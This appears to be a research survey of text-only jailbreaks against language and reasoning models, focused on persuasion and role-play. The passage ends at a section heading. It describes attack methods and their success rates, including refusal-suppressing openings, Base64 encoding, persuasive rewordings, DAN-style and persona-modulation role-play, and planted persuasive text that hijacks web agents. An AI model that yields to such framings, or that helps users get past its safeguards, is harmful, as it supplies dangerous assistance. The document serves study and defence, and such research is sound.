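# Persuasion and role-play as text-only jailbreaks against reasoning models

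## Text-only jailbreaks and reasoning models

Companies train their public language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or vandalism. A text-only jailbreak is a written prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without using images, audio or access to the model's inner workings. For example, in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, and it refused. When they asked again and added an instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement, GPT-4 answered the question.

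Later models had the same weakness. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic material remotely. The model fully answered the prompt that read like a circuit design exercise, but refused in one line when the prompt opened by asking how to do it.

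Persuasion and role-play are two systematic ways to reframe a request. Suppose a developer has told a model not to give away the ending of a detective novel. To persuade the model, a user might give it a reason to comply, for example by saying they are a teacher who must check thirty essays on the last chapter by morning. With role-play, the user might instead have the model play the detective, now retired, telling an old friend how the case closed. In both cases, the user still requests the ending in plain language.

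### How models learn to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then answer many questions, but it has no particular tendency to withhold anything until developers add one later.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the procedure at Anthropic. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some brought ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which marked it as the one to avoid. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a second model that scores replies roughly as the workers would have ranked them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce higher-scoring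 replies.

The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. This makes sense because a refusal is usually both the safest reply and the least useful. Training on a mixture largely solved the problem for everyday use. The assistants were very helpful and much less harmful, and larger preference models handled different mixtures better. But training on a mixture teaches the model to balance two aims, and a prompt can shift that balance.

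At OpenAI, refusal training came to mean teaching models to comply fully with safe prompts and decline unsafe ones. Yuan and colleagues describe this as brittle because the decision depends on the intent a prompt implies, and users control how much intent they reveal. That explains why o3 gave two answers to what was really one question. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which scores each reply for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product *h* × *s*. A clearly harmful reply receives no reward however useful it is, while a general or partial answer can still receive some. The model then depends less on inferring the user's intent, although the policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a harmful aim outright.

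### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues explained jailbreaks by the conflict between helpfulness and safety, which they called competing objectives. By 2023, developers were training models to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that a model that refuses fails at the first two.

The stop-sign prompt does this in two steps. An instruction to open with a certain phrase is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for ignoring harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Once the reply has opened with enthusiastic agreement, a refusal becomes very unlikely, because refusals seldom follow such agreement in the pretraining data.

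To test this account, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate probing for failures) and varied one part of the attack at a time. GPT-4 answered seven of the requests (22%) with the agreeable opening and two (6%) with a bare greeting in its place. A different attack, a list of rules that forbade the usual language of refusal, got answers to 25% of the requests, and the same list with its rules reversed got none. The comparisons are well chosen because the prompts in each pair are much alike except in the part that should matter under the theory, but the sample is small. The researchers described their confirmation as indirect because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4 or its training data.

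Their other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the requests when they were encoded that way. Its greater ability made it vulnerable to an attack that mostly didn't work on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the encoded requests.

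Persuasion and role-play both fit better under competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives "for research" and "for educational purposes" as examples of framings that strengthen the pull of helpfulness, and these are the simplest form of persuasion. Wei and colleagues put "DAN", a widely shared role-play prompt, in the same category because it consists of dense instructions on how to play a character. The fit is not exact, because an elaborate fictional set-up might also be unlike anything in the safety data, in which case both explanations would apply.

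Developers can train a model to resist a particular form of attack, but the model may then refuse harmless requests that take the same form. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and none of the role-play prompts in the study worked on it. However, it also refused a harmless request placed inside one of those prompts, and other attacks still succeeded on up to 84% of the 32 harmful requests.

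### The attacker's position and the kinds of text attack

The attacker in this setting sends and reads text, with roughly the same access as anyone who has an account. Wei and colleagues specify that the attacker uses a chat interface, cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data, and cannot edit earlier messages or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

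Someone who attempts a jailbreak through a real account also faces defences outside the model. OpenAI describes layers of protection that include the model's own refusals, classifiers that look for misuse, and later detection of abusive accounts. Most jailbreak research tests only the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, so the results understate how hard it is to attack the finished product. The model's own refusals have become stronger. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

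Within these limits attackers have found several quite different methods.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | What a human reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rewords the request and adds a reason to comply | An ordinary message |
| Role-play | Adds a persona, a scene and rules for the reply | Directions for a performance, with the request inside |
| Cipher or encoding | Rewrites the request in a code that the model can read | Scrambled text |
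| Less common language | Translates the request into a language with little training data | A plain request, for those who read the language |
| Meaningless suffix | Appends a computed string of characters | A plain request followed by gibberish |
| Automated search | Has a program, often an attacker model, rewrite the prompt until one version works | Almost anything |

Suffixes are a borderline case of a text-only attack because computing them requires access to some model's weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones, though far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Automated search is a method of finding prompts, and it overlaps with the other rows because many of the prompts it finds are role-play.

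Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, arranged these methods by how much they treat the model like a person. Suffixes and rare languages treat it as an algorithm with faults, role-play as something that follows instructions, and persuasion as a conversation partner. Their own method, persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), rewords requests using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

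For understanding refusals, though, it is more useful to group jailbreaks by whether the harmful request is readable. When a cipher works, it is probably because safety training never covered that cipher. This explanation is much weaker for persuasive prompts and role-play, which state the harmful request in the kind of ordinary words that are common in safety training. The model has the information it needs to refuse, so if it answers anyway, the fault probably lies in how it weighs the request against the surrounding text.

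However, rewording a request can obscure its purpose while leaving its content clear, as the circuit-design version of the pyrotechnic prompt did. This applies mostly to persuasion. Some claims about purpose are true, but a model that receives only text cannot check them.

Attacks also differ in how much they respond to the target model. A static attack applies one fixed template or transformation to every request. In Wei and colleagues' test of 32 requests, "AIM", a role-play template from a jailbreak-sharing website, worked on 75% with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. This shows that a static attack can fail completely once a developer has trained against its type. A one-shot attack is a prompt written for a particular request and sent once, such as a single PAP rewording. An adaptive attack revises its prompt after seeing the target's replies.

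Wei and colleagues approximated an adaptive attacker by counting a request as answered if any of 28 attacks worked on it. By that count both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered all 32 requests, although the best single attack reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. Their imaginary attacker only chose from a fixed menu. OpenAI's current multi-turn tests go further, with attackers that probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy during the conversation. If such an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. (OpenAI's system card also has "static" evaluations, but there the word refers to a fixed collection of prompts, many of them possibly tailored to a single request.)

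Studies in this area repeatedly use two collections of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. These 400 consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a passage of context.

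### What a reasoning model adds

Wei and colleagues studied models that began their answers immediately. Reasoning models first work through the problem in text called a reasoning trace, which is often long. Developers use reinforcement learning to make this reasoning more effective, so that the model tries different strategies and catches its own mistakes. Some models, such as the open model DeepSeek-R1, show the trace to the user, and others hide it.

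Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, express the change in two formulas. The first describes a successful jailbreak of an ordinary model:

$$M(P(x_{\text{harm}})) \rightarrow y_{\text{harm}}$$

Here *M* is the target model, *x*<sub>harm</sub> is a harmful request, *P* is whatever rewording or context the attacker puts around it, and *y*<sub>harm</sub> is a harmful answer. The second describes role-play with a reasoning model:

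$$M(C_{\text{persona}}, x_{\text{harm}}) \rightarrow (T, y)$$

A specific persona context, *C*<sub>persona</sub>, now replaces the general wrapper *P*, and the model produces a trace *T* as well as an answer *y*, which may be harmful or a refusal. The model generates *T* first and then generates *y* conditioned on *T*, so anything in the trace can steer the answer. A persuasive prompt fits the same scheme, with a reason to comply in place of the persona.

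Researchers can examine a model's reasoning trace as well as its answer, but the trace is imperfect evidence. Qin and colleagues treat it as a proxy for the reasoning that matters to the decision, not as a direct reading of the model's internal state. Traces may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its trace.

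Researchers have held two opposing expectations about how this extra step affects jailbreaks. The hopeful one is that reasoning helps the model recognize the trick. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier failures partly to models having to respond instantly, with no time to work through borderline cases. OpenAI therefore taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules. It showed a model the relevant rules beside each prompt, collected reasoning traces that referred to them, and then trained on the prompts and traces with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. It then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules. In OpenAI's showcase example, o1 receives a request for help evading the police, written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. In its reasoning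 trace, o1 decodes the message, states that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy and decides to refuse.

This is a single example, picked by the developer, and most of the task was decoding a cipher. A persuasive prompt or role-play has nothing to decode, so reasoning would have to help in another way, by checking whether the stated purpose or fictional frame changes what the answer would enable someone to do.

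Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, suggest that a model that considers a jailbreak step by step may rationalise breaking its own rules, although they acknowledge the intuition that the ability to reason should make a model better at spotting traps. For role-play, Qin and colleagues hypothesise more specifically that the model recognises the harm, but resolves the conflict between the safety policy and the persona in the persona's favour in its reasoning trace.

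The two traces that Yuan and colleagues printed for the pyrotechnic prompts do not settle the question. In the trace for the openly worded prompt, o3 identifies a request about explosives, cites the policy and concludes that it must refuse, as OpenAI would want. For the technical wording, the printed part of the trace goes straight to the calculation, without mentioning any danger or giving a reason to ignore it. A reasoning model could therefore give a harmful answer either without raising the risk in its trace or after raising it and arguing it away, and a reader could not tell which from the answer alone.

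## Persuasive prompts and the evidence for them

A persuasive prompt is a rewording of a harmful request that gives the model a reason to comply. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, define it more exactly. They begin with a request $q_i$ that the target model should refuse and a principle of persuasion $p_j$, such as deference to authority, and turn the pair into a new prompt:

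$$(q_i, p_j) \rightarrow q^{*}_{ij}$$

The new prompt must keep the meaning of $q_i$ and use $p_j$ to make an answer more likely. Begging doesn't qualify, because it offers no reason. In *Persuade AIs*, a talk about this research, Shi recounts adding "pretty please" to a forbidden question and getting another refusal. A rewording that changes the request doesn't qualify either. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword a question about self-harm, it produced a harmless request for healthier ways to cope.

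Keeping the meaning the same is harder than it sounds, and several of the results below are difficult to interpret because of it.

### The forty techniques

Zeng and colleagues collected their techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and sorted them under 15 strategies.

| Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information-based | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal |
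| Credibility-based | Expert endorsement, non-expert testimonial, authority endorsement |
| Norm-based | Social proof, injunctive norm |
| Commitment-based | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, public commitment |
| Relationship-based | Alliance building, complimenting, shared values, relationship leverage, loyalty appeals |
| Exchange-based | Favor, negotiation |
| Appraisal-based | Encouragement, affirmation |
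| Emotion-based | Positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal, storytelling |
| Information bias | Anchoring, priming, framing, confirmation bias |
| Linguistics-based | Reciprocity, compensation |
| Scarcity-based | Supply scarcity, time pressure |
| Reflection-based | Reflective thinking |
| Threat | Threats |
| Deception | False promises, misrepresentation, false information |
| Social sabotage | Rumors, social punishment, creating dependency, exploiting weakness, discouragement |

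They class the last three strategies as unethical because of their effects on the recipient. Some labels are unusual. For example, "reciprocity" here means adapting to the other person's way of speaking, while in the later studies in this section it means returning a favour.

Each technique comes with a definition and an example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. For logical appeal, the plain message is "Please quit smoking." In the reworded message, the speaker makes the same request but gives reasons for it, listing the diseases that smoking causes and saying that each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes and that quitting reverses some of the damage. The speaker then asks the smoker to make the logical choice.

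These reasons concern the smoker's own health, and the smoker could look them up. A model has no health to protect, so the reasons in a jailbreak are mostly about the user's purpose instead. In the successful logical appeals that Zeng and colleagues print, the user usually argues that people who understand a danger can better prevent it, and then asks for the information.

### PAP and its two studies

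In PAP, an attacker model fine-tuned for the task rewrites a request using a given persuasion technique. The target model receives the rewritten request as a single message. GPT-4 then scores the reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counts as a success.

Three annotators checked 240 of the prompts and found that 93% applied the intended technique correctly. About 10% included an instruction to adopt a persona and 8% set up an imaginary world, so PAP overlaps only slightly with role-play.

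Zeng and colleagues first ran a broad scan of GPT-3.5 with 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 categories in OpenAI's usage policies. They generated 20 variants for each pairing of a request with one of 40 persuasion techniques, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but the persuasive versions got at least some harmful answers in every category.

This study measured the share of prompts that drew a reply with the top harmfulness score. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, exceeding 60% in some categories, and threats worked poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often. Hateful and violent requests succeeded less often, which the researchers attributed to clearer existing guidelines on toxic text.

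The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeal showed the opposite pattern. Each of these results comes from 60 prompts made from only three requests, so one oddly worded request could change it considerably. The overall ranking of techniques is more reliable because it pools all the categories.

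The second study used 50 requests from AdvBench and five target models. The researchers trained a new attacker model on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the broad scan. For each request they went through the techniques one at a time, in a new conversation each time, until the judge reported a success. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a trial. With three trials, the share of requests that got a harmful answer was:

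| Target model | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% |
| Claude 1 | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% |

Three trials allow up to 120 prompts per request, so these figures measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds rather than the chance that a single message works.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that, within susceptible model families, stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from comparing attack success rates on GPT-4 (88%) and GPT-3.5 (86%), a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials the order reverses, with 92% for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-3.5.

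Claude 2 was also a capable model, but it gave no top-scoring harmful answers. This counts against the general claim that the ability to follow an argument is enough to make a model vulnerable. How a developer trains a model probably matters more. Zeng and colleagues mention that Claude 2 may have resisted the prompts because Anthropic used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model compares some of the replies that human workers would otherwise compare. They did not test this explanation.

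Claude's advantage could come partly from the attacker model, which had learned from successes against GPT-3.5. This can't explain everything, since the same attacker did well against Llama-2, another company's model. Claude 2 was also vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Of 3,850 prompts built from hand-written templates, mostly with fictional set-ups, 376 succeeded against it.

### Does the reason do the work?

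Tests of PAP compare a blunt request with a long, courteous, well-argued one. The added reason is only one difference, and often the request itself has changed too. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a demand for a guide to setting up a Ponzi scheme becomes a question about how such schemes work. GPT-3.5 might have answered because of the argument around the question, or because explaining a famous type of fraud is a milder request.

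This kind of softening can have a very large effect just by changing what is asked for. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and replaced each request with one for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of the 265 cases, the model then answered on all four attempts. The requests were borderline rather than plainly harmful.

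A fairer test keeps the request fixed and changes only the persuasive detail. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Co-author Robert Cialdini is a psychologist known for seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

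One of the two requests was for the model to call the user a jerk. In the authority version, the user said that Andrew Ng, a world-famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the control version, the promise came from Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. The rest of the message was the same. Using Ng's name raised compliance from 32% to 72%. The other request was for instructions to synthesise a local anaesthetic, and the same change raised compliance from 5% to 95%.

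Across 28,000 conversations covering all seven principles, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already close to its maximum or stayed close to zero.

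None of the control prompts used a principle of persuasion, yet GPT-4o mini's compliance with the anaesthetic request ranged from 0.7% with one control to 99.9% with another. Incidental wording therefore changed compliance about as much as any of Cialdini's principles did. A comparison without matched controls, like the one in the PAP studies, cannot separate the effect of persuasion from that of incidental wording.

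Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues then repeated the experiment on three reasoning models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) reports the results of 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% in the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

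This is the best evidence that persuasive cues affect reasoning models, but it covers a narrow range of requests. The researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 16-point gain doesn't imply any gain on requests that a model always refuses. The percentages also include partial answers, which gave some chemical steps but left out temperatures or exact amounts, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article based on an interview with the team.

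The smaller gain than in 2025 suggests that newer models are harder to persuade, although the requests had changed too. Models sometimes noticed the attempt, and in one reasoning trace from the flattery condition, the model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". The researchers told Dolan that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler. To create time pressure, they mentioned a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull technical details. The 51.3% figure therefore comes from partly disguised cues, and cruder versions might have done worse than no persuasion at all.

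### Which principles move which models

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam looked for each model's "persuasive fingerprint", the principles of persuasion it is most susceptible to. They had an attacker model rewrite the 520 requests in their copy of AdvBench once for each of Cialdini's principles, and sent the rewritten requests to six open models. On DeepSeek-R1, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 21% to 66%, and on Microsoft's Phi-4 from under 1% to 29%.

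Some of these gains come from extra attempts, because a request counted as answered if any of its seven rewordings worked, while the plain version got one try. The paper also reports improvements of 56% to 97%, but these figures are the increase divided by the new rate. For Phi-4, the 97% figure represents a rise of about 29 percentage points.

The researchers ranked the principles by how much harmful information each one drew out of each model. Scarcity came first overall and reciprocity last, but the order varied by model. Authority was the strongest principle for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the weakest for Llama 3.

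Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested the principles on web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. They took existing test copies of six popular sites and planted persuasive text in places such as a calendar entry or a profile. They counted an attack as successful when the agent abandoned its task and clicked a malicious link or button. This is prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party rather than the user, so it tests whether a model stays on task more than whether it refuses a harmful request.

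The benchmark combines 18 ordinary tasks with seven principles and five technical methods of manipulation, which gives 630 combinations. Attack success rates ranged from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successful attacks. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted into success rates.

| Principle | Compliance in reasoning models, control → persuasion (Meincke and colleagues, 2026) | Web agent runs in which the attack worked (from Korgul and colleagues) | Open models for which it ranked first (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam) |
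|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% → 83% | 31% | None |
| Unity | 23% → 45% | 18% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Social proof | 57% → 76% | 32% | None |
| Authority | 25% → 35% | 24% | Gemma 3, Phi-4 |
| Scarcity | 54% → 63% | 24% | Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Liking | 19% → 26% | 21% | None |
| Reciprocity | 24% → 31% | 25% | None |

The three studies rank the persuasion principles differently. Unity produced the second-largest gain in reasoning models but was the least effective principle against web agents. DeepSeek-R1 appears in two of the studies and was most vulnerable to unity in one and to authority in the other. If a model has a fingerprint of which principles work on it, that fingerprint does not carry over well from one kind of task to another.

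A likely reason is that each study tests particular sentences, and a principle can take many forms. Meincke and colleagues, for example, implemented commitment as a real exchange, in which the model answered an easier question before receiving the harder one. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had to fit it into one message, where it did poorly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that PAP has the same limitation with techniques that depend on a conversation. Meincke and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a ranking of the principles.

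In the web agent study, presentation mattered more than the choice of persuasion principle. When Korgul and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same attacks as links and as buttons, the links worked 6% of the time and the buttons 46%. Every attack in their benchmark used some persuasion principle, so there is no neutral version for measuring how much persuasion added.

### The argument from human persuasion

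Zeng and colleagues propose treating models as "human-like communicators", and Meincke and colleagues call their behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without human experience behind it. Both ideas rest on the argument that certain kinds of wording get people and models to comply for the same reason. If this is right, a century of social psychology should predict which prompts will work on a model.

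In general, these persuasion techniques do influence people, but the effects are often small and depend on the circumstances. In the door-in-the-face technique, for example, someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Later reviews, which Jordan summarises, found a correlation of only about 0.07 to 0.15 between the technique and compliance. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the jailbreak prompts themselves would persuade a person to hand over the harmful information.

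The matched experiments support the claim about models, at least for borderline requests, but Jordan's main experiment shows that it does not hold for every technique. Jordan tested door-in-the-face on nine models using mild questions. The small request was for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a certain criticism. The large request was to rank all the institutions of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The models nearly always declined the large request. Jordan then compared their answers to the small request when it followed the large one with their answers when it came first.

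Claude Opus 5 answered the small request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the large one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Four Anthropic models became more compliant, three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) became less compliant, and the other two showed no clear change. The pattern followed model family rather than capability, which is a further reason to doubt that stronger models are easier to persuade. On refusals taken from public benchmarks, the technique did not significantly increase compliance for any model.

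All nine models showed one part of the human effect. In people, the smaller request has to be a retreat from the larger one. The models likewise complied more with a request after refusing one on the same subject than after refusing one on a different subject. But this increase was often too small to outweigh the drop in compliance from having just refused something.

Whether the cause is the same is the weakest part of the argument. Meincke and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their results. Models learn from huge amounts of text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat family better than strangers, and human feedback then rewards them for being agreeable. One of the team's observations fits this well. They told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it hears that a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. (Zeng and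 colleagues also note that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in a common training corpus, but that says little about whether models learned to give in to it.)

However, if this explanation is right, models would probably behave like people but for different reasons. Psychologists attribute the door-in-the-face effect to guilt or to a sense of duty to match a concession. A model that has learned which replies usually follow which remarks could act the same way without either. It would also tend to behave differently from people wherever its later training differed, and the results do show differences. The effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times the size typical in social science, and the direction of Jordan's effect depended on who had built the model.

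People also turn against door-in-the-face when they recognise it. Jordan argues that recognition can't explain the models' reversals because none of 5,400 replies mentioned a tactic. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model may mention a tactic in its reasoning but not in its reply. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, a model mentioned the flattery in its reasoning trace.

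### Persuaded or misinformed

Another difficulty with calling these models persuaded is that many of the techniques are lies about who is asking or why. Zeng and colleagues classify only three as deception, but an expert endorsement can cite an invented expert, and a logical appeal can end with a false assurance that the purpose is academic. If a model treats such a claim as true, its answer may be reasonable given that false information. This happens to people too. Meincke and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a caller claimed to be a physician.

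Models seem to accept false statements easily. In later work that Shi describes, researchers argued with a model until it stated with fairly high confidence that the earth is flat. Repeating a falsehood was enough to make GPT-3.5 get easy questions wrong.

One way to distinguish the two failures is to ask whether the answer would be right if the user's claims were true. In the earlier example, the model must not reveal the end of a detective novel. If the user really is a teacher with thirty essays to check, telling them the ending is probably fine, and the model's only mistake is believing a claim it can't verify. If the user instead calls the model the finest literary critic alive, that is no reason to reveal the ending even if it's true, so a model that does so has weighed the request badly.

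By this test, misinformation cannot account for all of the evidence. In the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, it made no difference to the danger of a drug recipe whether the user praised the model's explanations or a computer was about to restart. In the unity condition, the prompt had the model's sister ask the question in place of a stranger, and compliance nearly doubled. (That prompt also cast the model as a chemistry student, as did its control, so the experiment tested persuasion inside a small piece of role-play.)

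PAP's results look more like the effect of misinformation. Its most effective techniques, logical appeal and authority endorsement, are the ones that most naturally include claims about purpose or official backing, while threats offer no such justification. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found something similar when they used PAP's logical appeal as a baseline. On four of their six models, it succeeded on more requests than all seven of Cialdini's principles combined.

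Measurements inside the model might also distinguish the two. *HARC* (2026) examines two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for one pattern of internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. In some layers the two patterns are largely independent. The researchers hypothesise that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harm pattern is present. They do not single out persuasion, but the same measurements could be used to study it. If a false story about the user's purpose weakened the harm pattern, that would suggest the model had been misinformed. If flattery weakened only the refusal pattern, the model would be answering a request that it still represented as harmful.

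## Role-play prompts and how they differ from persuasion

A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to answer, which a role-play prompt doesn't have to do. A role-play prompt gives the model a character to play, or sets up a fictional story, and places the request inside it, so that the model would have to break character or interrupt the story to refuse.

The role-play wrapper is the text around the request. A complete wrapper has a persona, a scene and rules. The persona is the character the model speaks as, and the scene is the situation in which the request comes up. The rules set the form of the output, such as its length, its headings or what it must leave out. In the detective-novel example, the persona is the retired detective and the scene is the conversation with an old friend. A complete wrapper would add rules, such as requiring a first-person speech that names the culprit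 and never breaks character.

*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, offers an explanation of how this could affect refusals. Post-training puts a model in the standard situation of an assistant answering a user. Its safety behaviour and its choice of which instructions to follow depend partly on that situation. A wrapper replaces that situation with a different one and relies on the model's skill at playing parts. The personas in the classification include AIs without rules, special modes such as a "debug mode", villains, split personalities and ordinary jobs. The scenes include stories, scripts and games that the model can win only by complying.

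Many role-play prompts lack one or two of the parts. A request for a short story may have only a scene, and the most famous role-play jailbreak has hardly any scene.

### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

That jailbreak is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". ChatGPT users began sharing versions of it soon after the chatbot's release in late 2022. They told ChatGPT to play DAN, a second AI defined by having no restrictions, and added detailed rules for how DAN should reply. The same text could go in front of any request, which made DAN a static attack and easy to pass on.

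Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied how such prompts spread. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. Many used role-play, often combined with other tricks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts worked on 95% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

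Anyone can copy a public jailbreak template, including a developer who wants to block it. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that 71% of the jailbreaks they tried on it succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard. It was fairly easy to get around, because changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

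Templates of this kind now rarely work on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed transformations, one of them DAN-style role-play, on two Anthropic models. Across all six, 0.17% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5.

A more flexible approach is to fit the character to the request. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps. The attacker picks a category of harm, writes a question in that category, chooses a character who would gladly answer it, and writes a prompt that gets the model to play the character. For the detective novel, a suitable character might be a gossip who ruins every plot. Doing this by hand takes one to four hours. An attacker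 model can do the last three steps in seconds, but the results are weaker.

Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker model. Their attacks raised the share of replies judged harmful from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4 itself, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open model Vicuna.

The low starting rates are a little misleading. The questions were meant to be ones the model would decline, but some of the printed examples are bland. One asks how a person might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model with no persona can answer these harmlessly, but a model playing a propagandist or a bigot gives a harmful answer because it is in character. Part of the increase therefore comes from models staying in character on an innocent question, which is a different failure from answering a forbidden one. However,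 the judge missed about a third of the harmful replies, so the true rates after the attack were probably higher.

Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models, although PAP had drawn no top-scoring harmful answers from it. The two studies used different questions and different standards of harm, so the 0% and 61% rates are not directly comparable. Still, a gap that large would be surprising if resistance to persuasion and resistance to role-play were the same.

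### Taking a wrapper apart

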